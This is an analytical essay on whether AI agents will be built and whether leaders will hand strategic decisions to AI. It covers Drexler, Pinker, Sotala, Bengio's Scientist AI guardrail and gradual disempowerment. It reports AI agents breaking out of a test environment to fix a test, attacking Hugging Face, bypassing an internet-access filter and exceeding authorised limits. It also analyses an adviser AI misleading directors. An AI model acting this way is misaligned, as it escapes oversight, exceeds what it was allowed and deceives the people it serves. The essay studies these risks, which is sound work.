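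| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits before February 2025 | Over 80% in May 2026 |
| Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026 | 26% in August 2026 |
| Firms with over $1bn in revenue that are scaling up agents | 27% a year earlier | 40% in August 2026 |

Anthropic produced these figures itself and used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude leads. The share of code that AI writes is weak evidence about autonomy in any case, because autocomplete also writes code while the programmer may still decide everything that matters. The 26% is more relevant, and its growth within six months is striking even if the ratings are too high.

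The firms in McKinsey's figures may give their agents very little to decide. The share of firms reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37%, while the share of large firms scaling agents rose by 13 percentage points. Many firms seem to be delegating before the advantage that Sotala expected appears in their accounts, perhaps because they expect it to come or fear being late.

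OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. OpenAI adds that "people still set our research priorities". Its agents are also less independent than "automated" suggests. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026), people had to intervene in over half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. The agents therefore completed less than half of those successful tasks without help, and an even smaller share of all the tasks of that length they attempted. Anthropic likewise says that Claude is not fully autonomous on any part of the work the company measured.

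These reports match Drexler's account of how AI research would change. He expected developers to apply each new system to particular development tasks, automating the work piece by piece while people kept guiding it. Neither company describes an agent that secretly rewrites itself, the scenario he argued against. Many specialised systems also exist, as he predicted, although a lot of them are the same few general models with different instructions, tools and additional training.

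He was wrong about the demand, at least for agents in the ordinary sense of systems that pursue a goal over many steps and act on their own. Customers pay for them and the laboratories rely on them, so nobody had to build them out of curiosity. A collection of services that people operated by hand could have written much of the same code, but people would still have had to do the hour of review in the example above, and many other hours of work. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on the dangers of AI, makes the same point about why laboratories build agents. It adds that AI systems tend to become more driven as training makes them more effective, and cites an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment to repair a faulty test. A few such incidents are consistent with the claim but cannot show how general the tendency is.

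Someone defending Drexler could say that a coding agent which stops when the bug is fixed is still a service, and that his doubts concerned agents with open-ended goals. This is true, and none of the figures measures demand for a system that runs for years in pursuit of some broad aim. Drexler also knew that people might want one. He described a system with free access to the internet and the single objective of moving money into certain accounts, which might bet on falling share prices and then crash a power grid. But this defence protects his forecast by narrowing it. Agents have moved from tasks that take a person hours to tasks that take days. Alexander, summarising the services model in 2019, thought that automating every part of AI research would be a "weird idiosyncratic project" and nobody's first choice. OpenAI now aims for something close to that, an automated AI researcher by March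 2028.

### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the machine learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed developing a powerful AI without agency, which they called "Scientist AI". It would explain the world from observations without acting in it, whether to please people or to imitate them. One part, a world model, would generate theories that might explain the data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions. Both would keep track of uncertainty, so that when several theories fit the data, the answer would reflect all of them instead of confidently stating the most popular one.

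Bengio and colleagues wanted human scientists to use such a system to speed up their research, including on AI safety. Branwen's two arguments count against this proposal, because a company that waits for people to run the experiments will be slower than one whose agents run them, and a system that can act may collect more useful data. The proposal also shares the weakness that Sotala and Yampolskiy saw in question-answering oracles, since a short program could query the system for how likely each of a thousand possible actions is to succeed and then carry out the best one.

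Bengio and colleagues also proposed a use that avoids much of this. A Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail for agents that other people build anyway. Before an agent acted, the guardrail would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if that probability was too high. It would not need to do the work better than the agent, and because it is a machine, checking every action would take far less time than human review. In the coding example, it would replace the reviewer whose hour became so expensive.

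The guardrail would check each decision without a person making it, but the check would be only as good as its risk estimates. Those would have to be accurate for unfamiliar actions by an agent that may be very capable, where past data help least. The 2025 paper sets out a research plan, and there is no finished system that could show whether this is possible. Someone would also have to choose how much risk is too much, and the company running the agent would have to accept delays and lost business when the guardrail blocked an action that would probably have gone well.

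## Would people in charge hand strategic decisions to AI?

Whoever runs an agent with a guardrail still has to decide how much risk is too much. A company could leave that decision to an AI system as well, along with decisions about which markets to enter or which products to release. In the 2010s, the critics Pinker and Drexler thought that people in charge would refuse to hand over such decisions.

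Most of the evidence on delegation concerns routine decisions about loans, prescriptions or lines of code. If people kept control of the few decisions that set the direction for all the others, the gradual takeover Sotala described might never finish.

### Pinker's objection

Pinker made the objection in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* and in *We're told to fear robots*, an extract adapted for Popular Science. He was responding to stories in which an AI takes an order too literally. In one, an AI told to keep the water behind a dam at a certain level floods a town. In another, an AI told to make paper clips turns everything within reach into paper clips, including people. Pinker thought such stories refuted themselves because the AI would have to be brilliant enough to rearrange matter but too stupid to see what people meant, and its designers would have to be geniuses who would yet "give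 it control of the universe without testing how it works".

A year later, Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* supported the point about testing with the history of accidents. Death rates from accidents at work, at home and in transport have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century, because governments and engineers studied the statistics and changed rules and designs. Pinker complained that people who warn about AI write as if none of this had happened.

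This history is a good reason to doubt a sudden handover but a weaker reason to doubt a gradual one, because people also come to trust a machine by testing it. A bank that lets a program approve small loans, watches the results and then raises the limit is behaving as Pinker expected, and it ends up delegating more. Sotala's gradual takeover could therefore happen without anyone skipping a test.

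It is also hard to test a program on strategic decisions. A program that makes a serious mistake 3% of the time still has about a 5% chance of making 100 decisions without one, since 0.97^100 is roughly 0.05. A trial of 100 decisions without a serious mistake is therefore good evidence only that the error rate is below about 3%. A lending program can complete such a trial in a morning, but a bank that makes five strategic decisions a year would need twenty years, and even then its directors might disagree about which decisions were mistakes. A cautious board would therefore keep such decisions for itself, though a less cautious one might assume from the program's excellent record on loans that it was just as good at strategy.

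The fall in accidental deaths also depended on accidents being frequent and small enough for people to study them and try again. If a powerful AI took over, nobody could revise the regulations afterwards.

Pinker returned to the subject in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), published on Why Evolution Is True. He accused people who spread fear of AI of imagining a technology without obvious safeguards and then announcing that it needs them. His example was Russell, whose list of ways to manage the risk Pinker took as a sign that the fears were ill-conceived in the first place. But a list of precautions is reassuring only if people take them, and they do so partly because they worry, as engineers do about bridges falling down.

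Pinker was also reassured because he saw the AI systems of his day as idiot savants, unable to solve problems they had not been set up to solve. That is no longer a fair description of language models. He also argued that an AI could not seize power without human cooperation, because people would have to give it control of factories and infrastructure. Sotala could accept that, since he argued that people would cooperate because they would benefit.

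### Fast decisions and slow ones

Drexler expected competition to push people to hand tactical decisions to AI. Computers react faster than people when they steer a vehicle or launch a defensive missile, and a trading firm that waits for a human may lose money. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and are less urgent, and it may be unclear what counts as a good result. Drexler reasoned that a system able to make excellent decisions could also suggest excellent options, so leaders could use its intelligence and still make the choice themselves.

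In an invented example, a bank's AI system draws up five plans, which would earn the bank $100m, $98m, $96m, $94m and $92m. If the system decided alone, it would pick the first. Directors who could not tell the plans apart and chose at random would earn the bank $96m on average, so keeping the final say would cost it 4%. The students in the Delaware experiments gave up at least 8% of their expected earnings to bet on themselves.

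Drexler argued that leaders could also keep control in emergencies by approving fast responses in advance. The United States, for example, took decades to develop a nuclear strategy that allows an immediate counterstrike. He thought events that called for a completely new strategy at superhuman speed would be rare, and that even then a leader could scan a list of good options and make a quick "gut choice". He expected senior people to keep their authority unless someone forced them out, because handing over ever more important decisions would bring growing risks and shrinking benefits.

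### Judging an adviser's options

The directors who chose at random kept the final say but contributed nothing to the decision. The system that wrote the list had already determined that the bank would earn between $92m and $100m, along with everything else the five plans had in common. The directors might have preferred to stay small and lend only to local people, but if the list left that out, they might never have considered it. A leader who makes a gut choice under pressure is in much the same position. Choosing gives leaders control only if they can judge the options or at least know what is missing.

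Drexler dealt with one part of this problem, the risk of an adviser manipulating the people it advises. Suppose a plan would earn the bank $100m, and the directors have a 50% chance of accepting it if they hear an honest account of the risks. If they refuse, the bank earns nothing extra. The expected gain from honest advice is then $50m. If the adviser can raise the chance of acceptance to 95% by playing down the risks, the expected gain is $95m. An adviser trained to bring about good results therefore has a reason to mislead the directors, even though it wants the bank to do well.

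Drexler proposed that developers instead train advisers to maximise what a plan would be worth *if* people accepted it. By that measure the plan scores $100m however likely the directors are to accept it, so misleading them would not raise the adviser's score.

This removes one motive for manipulation, but the adviser's estimates could still be wrong. Drexler warned that if developers compete by selling the advice customers like best, the advice will often be harmful, just as the news stories that attract the most attention are often false. He hoped that other AI systems could examine plans and point out problems. A bank could ask several companies' systems to criticise each plan, which would probably expose careless estimates. It would be less useful against mistakes that all the systems shared because they had learned from similar material.

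### When rivals speed up

People have time to deliberate over strategy only while the world changes slowly enough, and widespread use of AI might speed it up. Suppose that a bank's directors review once a year which regions to lend in, and that a good opportunity typically lasts six months. They will miss about half of the opportunities, while a rival whose AI system reviews the question every week will catch nearly all of them. The directors could keep up by meeting every three months. But if faster rivals shorten the typical opportunity to two weeks, quarterly meetings will catch only about 15% of them.

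Drexler's argument can hold even if events move much faster, provided leaders are willing to meet more often. It fails if the pace becomes too fast for any committee, and leaders cannot control the pace alone when their competitors also have AI.

Approving responses in advance would help only up to a point. It works for a nuclear counterstrike because planners can specify both the event and the response. Drexler added that human-approved strategies could allow "great flexibility" in extraordinary circumstances, but the more flexibility a strategy allows, the more of the decision passes to the AI. A board that authorised its AI system to enter or leave any market as conditions required would have approved a strategy but left most of the strategic decisions to the system.

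### Small decisions that add up

Leaders might also lose control of strategy by delegating many tactical decisions. In the Polish translation of his 2018 chapter, Sotala (2024) describes two ways companies give AI more power. They can let an existing system control more things, or they can upgrade it or add a new one to do things that no system could do before. Each change may be modest, and companies often combine the two.

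Speed is only one reason for such changes. Sotala cites the philosopher Robert Sparrow on why governments are drawn to weapons that act alone. Remotely piloted drones need a constant, high-capacity link to their operators. This limits how many a military can fly at once, and an enemy can jam the link or attack the satellites that carry it. A commander who lets drones choose their own targets is solving the technical problem of jamming, but if a whole army does the same, software will make many of the decisions that determine how a war goes.

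The bank could drift in a similar way. Suppose its directors want it to serve small businesses, which receive 60% of its loans. They delegate loan approvals, interest rates and advertising to separate programs. Consumer loans are slightly more profitable, so the programs shift lending toward them, and each quarter the share going to small businesses falls by a twentieth of its previous level. It never falls by more than three percentage points in a quarter, but after five years it is about 21%, and the bank has become a consumer lender without anyone deciding that it should.

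The directors can prevent this by setting a minimum share for small businesses or by reading the accounts. Many companies already drift without AI, and their boards sometimes notice and correct it. Drexler's distinction between tactical and strategic decisions can therefore hold up if somebody watches the total effect of the small decisions and can reverse it. Reversing it is harder if the bank has already dismissed the staff who knew how to lend to small businesses.

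### Advice that nobody overrules

Sotala worried that leaders advised by an AI might keep the final say but stop exercising it. His example, taken from Wallach and Allen, is of military robots that detect snipers and point them out to soldiers. Once the soldiers trust a robot enough to fire where it points, it is in effect choosing the targets, and arming it would only remove a formality.

Fear of blame could also lead officials to hand decisions to AI, even if they do not trust it much. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that a button for overruling the AI does not help if pressing it endangers an official's career, since she alone takes the blame if she overrules the system and is wrong.

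As an invented example, suppose an official thinks there is a 60% chance that a recommendation is wrong. She would lose 1 point of reputation by following bad advice and 10 points by overruling good advice. Her expected loss is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 if she follows the recommendation and 0.4 × 10 = 4 if she overrules it. She therefore follows it, although she thinks it is probably wrong. She would overrule the system only if she were more than about 91% sure it was wrong.

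An organisation can change how it assigns blame. If her superiors blamed her as much for following bad advice as for rejecting good advice, she would overrule the system whenever she thought it more likely wrong than right. People are sometimes blamed for not overruling a machine. After the crash in Tempe, prosecutors charged Vasquez because she had failed to step in. But she had missed a person in the road, and a bad strategy is seldom as obvious at the time.

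Bostrom and Yudkowsky were describing bureaucrats, while Drexler was describing the people at the top, who have fewer superiors to fear, which is a reason to expect more independence from them. But a chief executive answers to a board, and if she rejects the AI's plan and the company loses a billion dollars, the directors will be able to see the plan she rejected. This case fits Drexler's exception for leaders whom others force out, since he suggested that they might have lost the trust of more powerful people. A board could replace an executive who overrules the AI with one who doesn't, and humans would have made every decision.

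A leader may also have good reason to follow an AI adviser. If it has been right forty times in a row, following it again is probably sensible. Sotala imagines Google relying on an AI strategist that makes the company ever more powerful and nudges it into increasingly questionable actions, until society can no longer stop it. The executives in this scenario need not be foolish, at least at the start.

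A system that can only advise is still safer than one that can act. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warns that people could become dependent on an AI that only answers questions, yet still rates it as strictly safer than an AI without that restriction. Leaders who keep the final say can start exercising it again if they become suspicious, which may be impossible once they have given it up.

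### Losing influence without deciding to

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control even if no leader ever gave up a decision. In their view, economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work and thought, so anyone who runs them has to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. If AI becomes cheaper and better than people at almost every job, this dependence disappears.

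A government that depends on taxes from wages has to care whether its citizens can work, and they can pressure it by striking. If it collected most of its revenue from the profits of AI companies, it would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Those companies could also use their wealth to win friendlier laws, which would make them wealthier still. Kulveit and colleagues think these pressures would reinforce each other, so people could not rely on the state to protect them from the economy, or on the economy to protect them from the state.

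Competition would drive the handover, as in Sotala's account. Each AI system could do exactly what its owner asked, so the argument differs from Christiano's fear of systems that seek influence.

Drexler argued that senior decision makers would keep their authority, but that may not be enough to answer Sotala. A few hundred executives and ministers could keep their authority while everyone else lost the influence that came from being needed. The leaders themselves might have little left to choose, because any of them who slowed down would fall behind.

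Pinker's belief in institutions is probably the best reply. Oil-rich states offer a rough comparison, since their governments can also live on revenue that needs little of their citizens' labour. Some of these governments give their people very little say, but Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. So institutions can outlast the economic need for them, at least for several decades and in a country whose people still work. Kulveit and colleagues describe a world in which people are hardly needed anywhere, even as soldiers and police. There is no historical example of such a world.

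They suggest taxing revenue from AI, requiring human oversight of important decisions and measuring how much influence people still have. They also admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Their paper describes a mechanism but does not estimate how fast or how far the process would go.

### Who stopped what in 2026

In 2026 the heads of AI companies repeatedly halted their own systems. In July OpenAI found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. It then imposed a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026)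 that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

On 20 September an OpenAI agent got past a filter limiting its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and said that it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. A few days later, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

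The shelving is close to what Pinker predicted, because the company tested a system, disliked the result and accepted some loss by holding it back. The summer's events support him less, because the agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, so the damage happened during the test. Pinker had assumed that people could find out how a system behaves before it could hurt anyone.

Competition pushed the other way. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new safety policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation.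 Anthropic committed on its own only to the evaluators, the one step it could take without its rivals.

This is a weak test of Drexler's claim. The executives were deciding whether to keep running or selling a product that had misbehaved, and no AI system was a candidate to make that decision for them. OpenAI's agents still needed frequent human help with tasks lasting a few hours, and a company gives up little by keeping decisions that its systems can't yet make well. A two-week pause also does a company far less harm than one that lets a competitor get a year ahead.

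The harder case for Drexler would be a board whose AI adviser had a better record on strategy than its members. Companies rarely publish how often their directors reject AI advice, or what happens to the directors who do. Anthropic's leaders kept all their formal authority in February and used it to promise less because their rivals might not stop. That is compatible with Drexler's prediction, but it also resembles what Kulveit and colleagues fear, since competition had made one of the leaders' options harder to choose.
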